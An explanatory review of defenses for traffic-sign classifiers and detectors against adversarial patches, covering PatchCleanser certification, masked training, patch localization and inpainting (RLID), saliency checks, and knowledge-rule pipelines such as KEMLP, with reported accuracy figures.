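With PatchCleanser on, switching from normal to mask-aware training lowered clean accuracy from 96.1% to 93.7% for ResNet-50 and from 93.8% to 93.2% for the small network. The total loss is larger because PatchCleanser lowers accuracy even with normal training. An ordinary ResNet-50 without any defense read 99.2% of the clean signs correctly. On the 2,000 test images, ResNet-50 made about 126 errors with PatchCleanser and mask-aware training, compared with about 16 without any defense.

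### Which signs gain a certificate?

Saxena and colleagues do not break down the certified accuracy after training by type of sign, so the published figures do not show how many speed-limit images were certified. The best model certified 1,200 of the 2,000 test images, and the 800 it failed to certify could include all 651 speed-limit images. Some speed limits probably did gain a certificate, because the training removed the large errors under single central masks.

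The masks also impose a limit that no training can remove. Two masks that start at pixels 5 and 15 of the same row hide 18 of the 19 columns they span. On a 32-pixel image, that is enough to cover most of a two-digit number. If nothing legible remains, the classifier can only guess, and the sign cannot be certified with these masks.

The alternative is to change the sign so that its class is visible in more than one place. Huang tested this on handwritten digits by giving each digit its own color. Strip voting then certified 86.0% of the images against a 5×5 patch, up from 52.8% for the same digits in grey. Huang suggests more varied textures on real signs for the same reason. Shua and colleagues redesigned pictograms and showed that color can also help adversarial training, but they did not test a certified defense.

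### Would ordinary Cutout have done as well?

Saxena and colleagues call their baseline the original PatchCleanser, but it omits PatchCleanser's usual step of fine-tuning the classifier with Cutout, which blanks out random squares of the training images. For a 224×224 image, PatchCleanser uses two squares of 128×128 pixels, each covering up to a third of the image. The jump from 4.8% to 60.0% is therefore the difference between no masked training and mask-aware training.

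SVHN is a set of 32×32 photographs of house numbers, each centered on one digit, so the class depends on a small central symbol, as it does with road signs. In the original PatchCleanser experiments, a normally trained ResNet had a certified accuracy of only 0.9% on SVHN against a 2.4% patch. Training with Cutout raised this to 65.3%, without using the defense's own masks or favoring the center. Road signs show much the same pattern.

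Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, compared several kinds of masked training directly. One of them draws random pairs from the 36 masks that PatchCleanser will use, which is mask-aware training without the preference for the center. Another, Greedy Cutout, looks for the most harmful pair:

1. Try each of the 36 masks and keep the one that gives the highest loss.
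2. Leave it in place, try each of the other 35 as a second mask, and again keep the worst.
3. Train on the image with both masks.

This takes 71 predictions per training image, compared with 666 for trying every pair of masks. It resembles the grey-square search in Wu and colleagues' occlusion training, but the square stays blank. The table shows certified accuracy for a ResNet with 36 masks.

| Training | ImageNet, 3% patch | CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch | SVHN, 2.4% patch |
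|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 50.9% | 77.8% | 55.5% |
| Random pairs from the 36 masks | 49.0% | 73.8% | 50.4% |
| Random pairs from 9 larger masks | 49.1% | 77.4% | 55.7% |
| Greedy Cutout | 57.6% | 84.9% | 69.5% |

Random pairs of the defense's own masks did slightly worse than Cutout on all three datasets. Larger masks worked about as well as Cutout on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, perhaps because they prepare the network for harder cases than it will meet in use. Greedy Cutout did best, with a gain of 14 points over Cutout on SVHN. Searching through all the pairs gave almost the same results as the greedy search.

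These results support Saxena and colleagues' claim that a sign classifier needs some kind of masked training before PatchCleanser can certify many signs. Their other claim, that their version of this training is better than Cutout, has not been tested on signs, and the results of Saha and colleagues make a large advantage unlikely. Greedy Cutout looks like the more promising method to try next.

### How firm is the 60 percent?

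Certification takes 666 predictions per image, so Saxena and colleagues used a random 2,000 of the 12,630 test images. These images show at most about 421 physical signs, and photographs of the same sign tend to succeed or fail together. The 95% margin of error may therefore be closer to five percentage points than to the roughly two expected for 2,000 unrelated signs. Training each model only once adds further uncertainty. Together, these could not explain a gain of 55 points, but the 6.5-point difference between the two networks is less certain.

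They also tested PatchCleanser on signs with real patches, using 100 steps to compute each patch. With mask-aware training, PatchCleanser classified 85.7% of the patched signs correctly using ResNet-50 and 80.9% using the small network. With normal training, it did slightly worse than no defense (74.6% versus 76.6% for ResNet-50), because the classifier misclassified so many of the masked images.

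The 85.7% figure is optimistic because the attack placed the patch at a random location and raised the loss of the undefended classifier without accounting for the masks. An adaptive attacker would choose the location and look for a patch that still works after masking.

The 60.0% doesn't depend on the attack, because PatchCleanser's proof holds for any pattern on the patch. An attacker who knows the masks, the weights and the algorithm could lower the 85.7%, but not below 60.0% on these 2,000 images with one patch of the stated size. The gap between the two figures is the 514 signs that withstood this attack but have no certificate.

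### Larger patches

Huang also measured how certified detection on signs changes with patch size. Each of PatchCensor's masks covers 4.6% of the image when the patch covers 2%, and about a third when the patch covers 25%. In the table, masked training means fine-tuning on images with random blocks hidden.

| Patch size | Signs certified, no masked training | Signs certified, masked training | Alarms on clean signs, masked training | ImageNet certified, masked training |
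|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70.3% | 83.1% | 16.0% | 73.7% |
| 2.0% | 40.9% | 70.3% | 28.8% | 69.4% |
| 4.6% | 26.0% | 61.3% | 38.1% | 65.0% |
| 8.2% | 18.4% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 60.5% |
| 12.8% | 12.5% | 43.9% | 55.6% | 55.4% |
| 18.4% | 9.0% | 35.6% | 63.9% | 50.7% |
| 25.0% | 6.7% | 28.3% | 71.1% | 45.6% |

With 0.5% patches, signs are easier to certify than ImageNet photographs, as expected with 43 classes instead of 1,000. With patches of 4.6% or more, signs are harder to certify, and at 25% the defense raises an alarm on seven out of ten clean signs. About 98% of the readings it does verify are still correct, so its main failure with large patches is verifying too few signs.

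Masked training helps far more with signs than with other images. It raised PatchCensor's certified accuracy on signs by an average of 26.9 points across the seven patch sizes. The average gain was about five points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certified accuracy fell slightly on the food photographs. This fits the explanation based on the central symbol, because without masked training, little pushes a network to learn the few other features that separate one sign from another.

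The table also allows a rough comparison with PatchCleanser. PatchCensor hides whole 16-pixel tiles, so its certified accuracy falls in steps as the patch grows. The 2.4% patch that Saxena and colleagues used is 35 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, just over two tiles, so it needs the same masks as a 4.6% patch. PatchCensor would therefore certify 61.3% of the signs against it, close to PatchCleanser's 60.0%.

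Detection is normally much easier to certify than recovery, so this is a surprisingly good result for PatchCleanser. But the networks, image sizes and test images all differ, so a direct comparison could show a gap. If the two certify about the same share of signs, PatchCleanser is the better choice for a driverless car with enough computing power, since it also returns a class when a patch is present.

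Saxena and colleagues tested only one patch size, smaller than the patches in the adversarial training studies. Rao and colleagues used 8×8 patches on 32×32 images. To cover these with at most 36 masks, PatchCleanser would need masks 12 pixels wide, and two of them together could hide 28% of the sign. Certified accuracy would almost certainly fall below 60%, but nobody has reported by how much.

A certificate that a car can check on the road would be even harder to obtain. Zhou and colleagues' MRCert guarantees such a certificate for every patched version of a clean image only if the classifier's prediction for that image stays the same under any four masks, and four 9×9 masks can hide nearly a third of a 32×32 sign.

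### Other certificates, and signs in street scenes

Other certified defenses lack results for road signs. *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping* (Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2021) takes a majority vote over random crops of the image instead of strips, and reports improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On a speed-limit sign, many crops would miss the digits, so the method might have the same problem as strip voting.

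For detectors, researchers have certified the narrower property that a patch cannot hide an object. *DetectorGuard* (2021) measures this as certified recall, the percentage of real objects that no patch within the limits can make the system miss. It distinguishes patches far from the object, close to it, and on top of it. A sticker on a sign is in the last group. The tests use two general object datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO, and the street scenes of KITTI.

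*ObjectSeeker* (2022) also certifies detectors against hiding patches on VOC and COCO. Stop signs are one of COCO's 80 object classes, so an average over all the classes is weak evidence about stop signs.

Even a high certified recall for signs would cover only part of the task, because a detector protected against hiding could still find a stop sign and label it as a speed limit sign. A complete guarantee would have to cover both detecting and correctly classifying the sign with the same patch in the scene.

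## Can the patch be found and removed before the sign is read?

PatchCleanser hides every part of the sign in turn because it does not know where the patch is. A defense that could find the patch would have to hide only that one place, and the classifier would have to run only once. Defenses of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Mark the suspicious pixels. This gives an estimated mask M̂, with ones where the patch seems to be and zeros elsewhere.
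2. Remove what is there by darkening it, painting it black or repainting it to match its surroundings.
3. Pass the cleaned image to the ordinary classifier or detector.

The defense first estimates a mask M̂, which is 1 where it detects a patch and 0 elsewhere. If it then paints the detected region black, the cleaned image is x · (1 − M̂), where x is the input image. There is no proof that the detection step finds every patch, and it can also wrongly mark part of a clean sign.

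### Looking for sharp edges

Computed patches are usually full of abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, use these changes to find them. For each pixel, they compute how quickly the color values change toward its neighbors. (This is a gradient of the image, unlike the gradient of the loss that attackers use.) They rescale the results so that the weakest edge in the image gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. They then divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15×15 pixels and keep the gradients only in blocks where the average exceeds 0.1. The cleaned image is

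x · (1 − λg)

where g is the remaining gradient at each pixel and λ sets the strength of the defense. The product λg is capped at 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. Despite its name, the method darkens busy regions more than it smooths them.

On ImageNet, a patch covering 2% of the image lowered a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and local gradient smoothing raised it to 70.9%. On clean images, the defense lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. The patches sat near the border of the image and rarely touched the object, so the defense could darken them without losing anything important. That may not be true of road signs, where a sticker always covers part of the sign.

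### Looking for regions that decide the answer

A patch that changes the predicted class must strongly influence the network's output, so a defense can look for it with a saliency map, which shows how much each part of an image contributes to the prediction. An early method called digital watermarking hides the most influential region, but on a clean image that region is the object itself. When Naseer and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, it reached 67.7% accuracy with a patch covering 2% of the image and 52.8% with no patch.

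Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, therefore check whether an influential region is harmful before they raise an alarm:

1. Compute a saliency map for the predicted class and keep the areas above 15% of its maximum.
2. Do the same for other classes that the model recognizes in parts of the image, and subtract the areas they share.
3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many of them the model now assigns to the suspicious class.
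4. Paste the same shape filled with random noise and record the model's average confidence.

An adversarial patch changes the model's prediction on many images, while noise of the same shape leaves the model confident. A large harmless region can also cause errors, but only by covering the objects, so replacing it with noise lowers the model's confidence too. SentiNet learns the boundary between these two cases using only clean images.

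SentiNet's road-sign test used a detector with tampered training data instead of an adversarial patch. The tampering made the detector classify any stop sign with a yellow flower on it as a warning sign. Chou and colleagues put the flower on 145 LISA stop signs, and it fooled the detector on 134 of them. SentiNet caught 114 of those (85%) but also raised an alarm on 19 of the 145 clean signs (13.1%). The researchers attribute these errors to this detector's coarse saliency maps, which include areas unrelated to the flower. In a separate test with a printed adversarial patch next to a banana, SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7% of video frames and raised false alarms in 9.8%.

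The pasting step could cause further false alarms on speed-limit signs. If SentiNet cuts the "50" out of a clean sign and pastes it over the digits of a 30 or an 80 sign, the model should classify the result as a 50 sign, so SentiNet could mistake the digits for a patch. SentiNet might also miss a per-class patch, because a pattern computed for stop signs may not fool the model on other signs.

SentiNet takes about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly to divide the image into candidate regions. A car at 50 km/h travels 35 meters in that time.

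### Training a network to find patches

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network to mark patches instead of relying on a clue chosen by hand. This segmenter gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a patch, and the defense marks all pixels above 50%. The segmenter first trains on 55,000 images with patches computed against an object detector. In the next stage, called self adversarial training, PGD changes the colors inside a random square to make the segmenter mislabel as many pixels as possible, and the segmenter trains on the result. This stage needs no labeled objects, because the developer knows where the square is.

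An attacker may still get the segmenter to miss part of the patch, so a second step completes the shape. Suppose the patch is a square with sides of s pixels. The defense considers every such square Q in the image and hides all of Q if

(number of pixels on which M̂ and Q disagree) / s² ≤ γ

where γ is the tolerated error. With s = 100 and γ = 0.2, the segmenter can mislabel up to 2,000 pixels and the completed mask will still cover the whole patch. If the size is unknown, the defense tries several sizes and combines the masks. This guarantee is much weaker than PatchCleanser's, because nothing limits how many pixels an attacker can make the segmenter mislabel.

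On the COCO images of everyday objects, a 100×100 pixel patch reduced a detector's mAP from 49.0 to 14.4. The defense raised it to 45.0, or to 44.0 when the attacker also targeted the segmenter. Under that adaptive attack, self adversarial training of the segmenter raised mAP from 18.7 to 40.5, and shape completion raised it further to 44.0. On images without a patch, mAP stayed at 49.0 with the defense, so false alarms must have been rare or harmless on these images.

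Liu and colleagues also tested the defense on 138 photographs of printed patches, where it reduced the number of successful attacks from 11 to 3. They did not test it on a dataset of road signs. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) later ran tests that included a printed patch on a stop sign, and they report in *AdROD* that realistic patches with irregular shapes can defeat the defense.

### Filtering inside the network

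*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) blurs the feature maps, the grids of responses from the network's first filters, without searching for the patch. A sticker causes a spike in these maps at its location, and blurring flattens the spike.

One test of blurring used LISA-CNN, 40 stop signs and the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. Stickers computed for the undefended network succeeded on 90% of the signs. Blurring the photograph with a 5×5 filter reduced the success rate to 67.5%, and blurring the feature maps reduced it to 17.5%. But blurring the feature maps also made the network misread 12.5% of the stop signs without stickers.

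A gentler version builds the smoothing into training. It adds a penalty to the loss:

L = cross-entropy + α · TV(F)

Here F is the first-layer feature maps, and TV, the total variation, is the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring values. The penalty makes the network learn filters that respond smoothly. An attacker with full knowledge of this network succeeded on 17.5% of the signs for the most favorable target class. When Raju and Lipasti added the same penalty to the attacker's loss, so that the stickers would cause smoother features, the rate rose to 20%, which is one more sign out of 40. With another kind of smoothing penalty, the rate was 10% at first but rose to 47.5% when the attack was adapted to that penalty.

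The total-variation version lowered clean accuracy from 91% to 85.6%. The attack may also have been fairly weak, because adversarial training against whole-image noise reduced its success rate to 20% here but did little to protect stop signs in the study by Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik.

### A defense built for road signs

*Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (Chen and Wei, 2023) presents RLID, a method designed to restore what the patch has covered. A localizer marks the patch, and an inpainter repaints the marked area. Both use features from an encoder, an eight-block network that turns the image into a compact description.

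The localizer combines two clues. One branch looks for regions with abnormally large feature values, which patches tend to cause in the deeper layers. The other looks for the outline of the patch, where the picture suddenly stops matching its surroundings. Because a patch usually covers less than 3% of the image, a localizer that marked nothing at all would be right about 97% of the pixels. Chen and Wei therefore weight the two kinds of error differently:

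L_hole = relu(R̂ − R) + α · relu(R − R̂)

R is the true patch region, R̂ is the localizer's prediction, and relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term grows when the localizer marks clean pixels, and the second grows when it misses patch pixels. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

The inpainter first adjusts the features in the marked area so that their mean and spread match those of a narrow ring around it. Using the whole image would mix in the background behind the sign. Further layers then fill in the details. The inpainter is trained to match the original image's pixels and the features that a separate, pretrained network computes from that image. The deeper features, where a patch has the most effect, get more weight. The inpainter is also trained to fool a discriminator, a network that learns to tell repainted images from real ones.

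Training both parts on one encoder from the start worked poorly, probably because marking a region requires a yes-or-no answer for each pixel, while repainting requires detail. Chen and Wei therefore train in stages:

1. Train the localizer with a temporary encoder.
2. Use its masks to train the main encoder and the inpainter.
3. Freeze the main encoder and fine-tune the localizer to work with it.
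4. Freeze the localizer too, and train the inpainter further.

The classification tests used three attacks on GTSRB. One places ordinary printed stickers, such as cartoon pictures, at the most harmful position it can find. The other two, the patch attack by Brown and colleagues and a similar method called LaVAN, each compute a pattern and place it at a random position. The table shows accuracy when the attacks cover 5% of the image.

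| Network | Defense | No patch | Ordinary stickers | Brown patch | LaVAN patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 97.4% | 29.5% | 45.1% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Digital watermarking | 90.8% | 53.1% | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Local gradient smoothing | 95.8% | 52.3% | 83.6% | 85.3% |
| ResNet-50 | RLID | 95.5% | 83.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| VGG19 | None | 97.0% | 35.9% | 19.4% | 22.8% |
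| VGG19 | Digital watermarking | 81.9% | 36.6% | 34.0% | 36.1% |
| VGG19 | Local gradient smoothing | 96.0% | 37.0% | 64.2% | 68.3% |
| VGG19 | RLID | 96.4% | 78.3% | 89.5% | 87.9% |

RLID was the most accurate defense against every attack and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. It did not change clean accuracy on a third network, Inception-V3. Each computed patch in the table had to work on many images. Patches computed for single images were much more harmful to the undefended ResNet-50, which read only about 2.5% of the signs correctly. With RLID, it read 91.3% correctly with the Brown patch and 89.1% with LaVAN.

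RLID did worst on the ordinary stickers. They have no computed texture to detect, and the attacker chooses where to place them, so they may cover the symbol more often than the randomly placed patches do.

These results come from unusually good photographs. Chen and Wei used only GTSRB images of at least 90×90 pixels and tested on 800 of them, although some signs in the dataset are only 15 pixels across. Images this large mostly show signs from close up, when a car has little time left to react.

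RLID was also trained on the attacks it was tested against. Chen and Wei report that a model trained on one attack works well against another if the patches have similar shapes, but that its effect is "greatly reduced" if the shape is very different or the edges are smoother. They give no figures for this, although an attacker can easily cut a sticker into a new shape or blur its edges.

### Signs in street scenes

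Chen and Wei also tested RLID with the YOLOv4 detector on TT100K, a collection of Chinese street scenes. They cropped the scenes so that the signs took up more of the image. The patches covered 3% of each image.

| Attack | Undefended mAP | With local gradient smoothing | With RLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.89 | – | – |
| Ordinary stickers | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Brown patch | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
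| LaVAN patch | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

RLID recovered only about a third to a half of the lost mAP. The researchers attribute this to larger images needing finer detail and to the background interfering with repainting. These figures are rough because the test set had only 50 images in ten classes, and they do not include the defended detector's mAP on clean scenes.

### How RLID fared when the attacker knew of it

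To test RLID against an attacker who knows about it, Chen and Wei used BPDA, a method by Athalye and colleagues for attacking defenses that block the gradient. The attacker runs the real defense on the image but computes the gradient with a simpler function in its place, usually one that returns the image unchanged. With patches covering 5% of the image, ResNet-50 with RLID read 89.4% of the signs correctly under the Brown attack and 88.0% under LaVAN. Accuracy was 77.4% and 68.5% with local gradient smoothing, and 5.0% and 15.0% with digital watermarking.

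Chen and Wei compare these results with the first table above and conclude that RLID lost about three points. But the undefended network's accuracy also fell, from 45.1% to 4.4%. BPDA can't explain that drop, because this network has no defense to get around, so the attacks must have differed in some other way. The attackers probably computed a new patch for each image. Compared with its results on the earlier single-image patches, RLID lost only one or two points.

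The loss may be this small because the attack was weak. Once RLID has found a patch, it repaints the whole area, so changing the colors inside the patch has little effect on the final image. A gradient computed as if RLID left the image unchanged therefore misleads the attacker. A better attack would first try to keep the localizer from marking the patch, as Liu and colleagues did when they attacked their own segmenter. RLID consists of ordinary network layers, so an attacker could compute most of the true gradient. Chen and Wei describe no attack on the localizer, but an attacker might start from their finding about smooth edges.

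### Mistaking the sign for a patch

Road signs have bold symbols and hard edges so that drivers can read them from far away, and many of these methods search for those same features. In local gradient smoothing, the strongest edge in an image always gets the value 1, even if there is no patch. A sharp edge two pixels wide that runs straight through a 15×15 block covers 30 of its 225 pixels. If all 30 have values near 1, the block's average is about 0.13, above the threshold of 0.1. The edge of a black digit on a white background can therefore trigger the darkening.

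Local gradient smoothing was fairly harmless for classifiers. It lowered clean accuracy on GTSRB by 0 to 1.6 points, probably because darkening the edges of a black digit makes it thicker but leaves it legible. The detector results are more worrying, because in two of the three attacks on TT100K, mAP was lower with the defense than without it. The defense must therefore have damaged signs or their surroundings as well as the patches.

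Hiding the most influential region is riskier, since on a clean sign that region is usually the symbol. Digital watermarking lowered VGG19's clean accuracy by 15 points. RLID's trained localizer seems to distinguish a patch's outline from a sign's edges much better, but Chen and Wei report only clean accuracy, not how often the localizer marked something on a clean sign. A false alarm that the inpainter repairs well would not lower clean accuracy.

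### Erasing or inventing the symbol

Even a mask that covers the patch exactly does not recover the part of the sign underneath. A square patch that covers 5% of an image is 22% as wide as the image, enough to hide most of one digit on a speed-limit sign. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) point out in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that masking such a sign makes the speed limit ambiguous. Saxena and colleagues found the same problem with PatchCleanser's central masks.

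Repainting the patch area instead of blacking it out may improve accuracy by much less than the 19 points Chen and Wei measured. When they replaced the inpainter with plain black, accuracy under the Brown attack fell from 92.9% to 73.9%. But their classifier had not trained on signs with black squares, and training on masked signs greatly improved the results with PatchCleanser. Liu and colleagues also recommend such training for detectors whose input has black areas.

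Repainting also cannot recover information that is no longer in the image. If the patch covers only part of a digit, the inpainter can continue the visible strokes. But if it covers the whole first digit of a 30 sign, the rest of the sign fits 50 or 80 equally well. The inpainter is trained to produce realistic images, so it may draw a convincing "8". The classifier would then report 80 with high confidence, whereas replacing the patch with a black square might have made it less certain.

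Nobody knows how often this happens, because Chen and Wei do not break down RLID's errors by sign class or patch position. A more cautious system could check whether the mask covers the symbol and, if so, report that it cannot read the sign.

### Counting the shapes on a sign

Zimmer and colleagues avoid the problem of repainting by only raising an alarm. Their defense divides the sign into segments with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation network, and treats the sign as attacked if the number of segments exceeds a threshold ν.

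This defense was designed for an infrared attack rather than a printed patch. The attacker prints a pattern of small squares on transparent film and shines an infrared flashlight through it onto the sign. People see nothing unusual, but a camera without an infrared filter records the pattern, which can cover the whole sign. The table gives the results on photographs of real signs under this attack.

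| Camera | Clean images | Attacked images | Threshold ν | False alarms on clean images | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 54 | 400 | 22 | 0% | 97.95% |
| In a moving vehicle | 476 | 1,158 | 9 | 3.4% | 74.7% |

The researchers chose each threshold using the same images they then tested it on, so the results in both rows are probably too favorable. Zero false alarms on only 54 clean static images is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

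The two thresholds differ because the moving camera recorded signs from as far as 30 meters away, where they look small and the network finds fewer shapes. A car drives toward each sign, so its threshold would need to change with the sign's size in the image.

The method might not work nearly as well on stickers. The infrared pattern breaks a sign into many small segments, but two plain black bars would add only a few. Dirt, graffiti or a detailed pictogram could add more than that to a sign nobody has attacked.

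### Repainting with diffusion models

Newer removal methods use diffusion models, image generators that turn random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. *IAP* (2025) describes two such methods. DIFFender uses text to guide both finding the patch and restoring the image. DiffPAD finds the patch by increasing the image's resolution and converting the result to a black-and-white mask.

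*DisPatch* (2025), a defense for object detectors, regenerates the whole image, so it repaints a patch of any shape or texture without having to find it first. It lays a checkerboard over the image and uses a diffusion model to repaint the black squares, with the white ones as context. A parallel pass repaints the white squares using the black ones. On a road sign, this also repaints the symbol, even when there is no patch. If the squares are as large as a digit, the model could put the wrong number on a clean sign.

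Diffusion models may also be too slow for a car. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a delay of about 200 milliseconds per frame for DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, and about 10 milliseconds for local gradient smoothing. A driving system that processes 20 frames per second has only 50 milliseconds for each frame. RLID needs one pass through its networks, so it should be faster than a diffusion model, but Chen and Wei do not report its running time.

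## Can a sign's shape, color and text expose a wrong reading?

A patch on a stop sign usually leaves the outline and much of the red surface visible. If the classifier labels the sign a speed limit, the octagonal outline contradicts that label, because speed limit signs are round in Germany and rectangular in the US. A defense can check for such contradictions without finding the patch or having any information about its appearance.

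*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete sign reader built on this idea. The pipeline, KEMLP, combines an ordinary classifier with 18 auxiliary models that each recognize an attribute of the sign, such as its border or digits.

### Rules in two directions

KEMLP connects attributes and classes with two kinds of rule. An example of an attribute-to-class rule is that an octagonal sign is a stop sign, and the matching class-to-attribute rule is that a stop sign is octagonal. The direction matters for signs that share a border. Every 50 km/h sign has a red ring, but other signs have one too, so the ring alone can't identify the sign as 50 km/h.

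Gürel and colleagues wrote two rules for each of 12 of the 43 GTSRB classes, one from class to attribute and one from attribute to class. Six of these classes have a border unique among the 12: stop, yield, priority road, do not enter, construction area and end of previous limitation. For the other six (speed limits of 20, 50 and 120, no vehicles, keep right and turn left ahead), the attribute-to-class rule uses the sign's content, such as the digits "50" or an arrow.

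The auxiliary models see only part of the image, so that they do not simply repeat the main classifier's mistakes:

1. GrabCut, a conventional image-processing algorithm, separates the sign from the background.
2. For the border models, the pipeline deletes everything except the border pixels. A small network then answers one question, such as whether the border is an octagon.
3. For the content models, the pipeline keeps only the inside of the sign and reduces it to its edges. Other networks then look for digits, arrows or a blank surface.

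The pipeline has separate octagon models for the two rules, because different mistakes do harm in each case. Under "an octagon is a stop sign", the costly mistake is to see an octagon that isn't there. Under "a stop sign is an octagon", it is to miss a real one. The training loss is therefore

L = a · (average cross-entropy on signs with the attribute) + b · (average cross-entropy on signs without it)

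with b much larger than a for the first model and a much larger than b for the second.

### Weighing the evidence

The rules are not absolute. KEMLP gives each one a weight and combines them in a factor graph, a diagram that links uncertain statements through weighted rules. Let o be the answer to the question "Is this a stop sign?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each possible answer gets a score:

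score(o) = b_o + w_main · [o = s_main] + Σ w_i · [s_i ⇒ o] + Σ w_j · [o ⇒ s_j]

Here s_main is the main classifier's answer, s_i and s_j are the answers of the auxiliary models, and b_o is a constant that can favor one answer. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The statement "s ⇒ o" is false only when s is 1 and o is 0. The probability of each answer is proportional to exp(score).

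Suppose stickers make the main classifier misread a stop sign, while both octagon models still see an octagon. With invented weights of 2 for the main classifier and 3 for each rule, and with b_o = 0, the scores are:

| Rule | Points for "stop" | Points for "not stop" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer matches the main classifier | 0 | 2 |
| An octagon is a stop sign | 3 | 0 |
| A stop sign is an octagon | 3 | 3 |
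| Total | 6 | 5 |

The probability of "stop" is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵), or 73%, so the pipeline corrects the reading. The last rule did not affect this result, because it holds for both answers. It matters in the opposite attack, where a patch makes the classifier read a round speed limit sign as a stop sign. Neither octagon model detects an octagon, so "stop" gets 5 points, "not stop" gets 6, and the probability of "stop" is 27%. With 12 classes, the pipeline outputs the class with the highest probability.

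KEMLP learns the real weights from training images. On clean images the main classifier is almost always right, so the learning procedure would give it nearly all the weight. Gürel and colleagues therefore flip its answer at random in some examples, and the share they flip reflects how common they expect attacks to be. They don't change the auxiliary models' answers, so the learned weights suit attacks that fool only the main classifier.

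### When the theory promises an improvement

Gürel and colleagues also prove a condition under which the pipeline is more accurate than the main classifier alone. They measure accuracy as an average over clean and attacked images, weighted by how common each is. Each auxiliary model has a truth rate and a false rate. For the model behind "an octagon is a stop sign", the truth rate is the share of stop signs on which it reports an octagon, and the false rate is the share of other signs on which it reports one. For the model behind "a stop sign is an octagon", the truth rate is the share of other signs on which it reports no octagon, and the false rate is the share of stop signs on which it reports none.

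With n rules in each direction, let

γ = (α_main − ½ + sum of truth rates in one direction − sum of false rates in the other) / (n + 1)

where α_main is the main classifier's accuracy. There are two ways to assign the directions, and γ is the smaller result. The pipeline is better than the main classifier if, on clean images and on attacked images alike,

γ > √( 4/(n + 1) · ln(1/(1 − A_main)) )

where A_main is the main classifier's weighted average accuracy. The proof assumes that the models make errors independently of one another once the true class is known and the image is known to be clean or attacked. It also assumes that the main classifier errs equally often on both answers and that the pipeline uses the best possible weights.

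The condition is hard to meet on road signs. In the sticker test described below, the main classifier correctly read 100% of the clean stop signs and 5% of the stickered ones, an average of 52.5% if both are equally common. The question "Is this a stop sign?" has one rule in each direction, so n = 1 and γ would have to exceed 1.22. Even perfect octagon models would give a γ of only 0.75 on clean signs and 0.275 on stickered ones. The pipeline still did better than the main classifier, but the theorem does not predict that improvement.

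The condition becomes realistic with more rules. If each auxiliary model's truth rate were 0.8 higher than its false rate, seven rules in each direction would be enough. But a road sign has little to check beyond its outline, color scheme and symbol. The two octagon models also use the same border pixels from the same GrabCut result, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

The theorem does not certify robustness either, because it takes the auxiliary models' accuracy under attack as given and puts no bound on how far an attacker can lower it.

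### Results on stickered stop signs

For the sticker test, Gürel and colleagues replaced the German stop signs in their data with American ones. They pasted the stickers computed by Eykholt and colleagues onto the same 40 stop signs. They compared the pipeline with two other models, one trained with whole-image adversarial training and one with the occlusion training of Wu and colleagues, and also used each model as the pipeline's main classifier. The table shows accuracy on the 40 signs.

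| Main classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, in KEMLP | Stickers, alone | Stickers, in KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 100% | 100% | 5% | 87.5% |
| Whole-image noise, ε = 8 | 97.5% | 100% | 37.5% | 90% |
| Whole-image noise, ε = 16 | 87.5% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Whole-image noise, ε = 32 | 62.5% | 100% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Occlusion training, 5×5 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Occlusion training, 7×7 | 57.5% | 100% | 32.5% | 100% |

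The rules raised the normally trained classifier's correct readings from 2 to 35 out of 40. A classifier trained with occlusion by a 5×5 square read 36 correctly without the rules and all 40 with them.

The 7×7 row overstates the benefit of the rules. Wu and colleagues' own 7×7 model read every clean stop sign and about 90% of the stickered ones, though on a different network and dataset. The 7×7 model tested here failed on 17 of 40 clean signs, so something probably went wrong in its training. The row still shows how much the auxiliary models contribute, since the pipeline read all 40 stickered signs correctly when its main classifier alone read only 13.

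The stickers were a weak test of the defense because Gürel and colleagues reused existing ones and did not compute new ones against the octagon models or even the retrained main classifiers. They explain that some steps, such as GrabCut, have no gradient, which rules out the standard white-box attack on the whole pipeline.

Gürel and colleagues came closer to an adaptive attack in their tests with whole-image noise. In one version, the attacker computes the noise on the main classifier. In another, the attacker trains a copy of the whole pipeline on the pipeline's outputs and computes the noise on the copy. At ε = 8, the rules raised the normally trained classifier's accuracy from 43.1% to 71.8% against noise computed on the main classifier, and from 60.5% to 76.2% against noise computed on the copy. Adversarially trained classifiers gained only 1.3 to 9.4 points under the copy-based attack.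 Gürel and colleagues take the improvement under both attacks as evidence that the pipeline's robustness does not come merely from blocked gradients. They did not run a copy-based attack with stickers.

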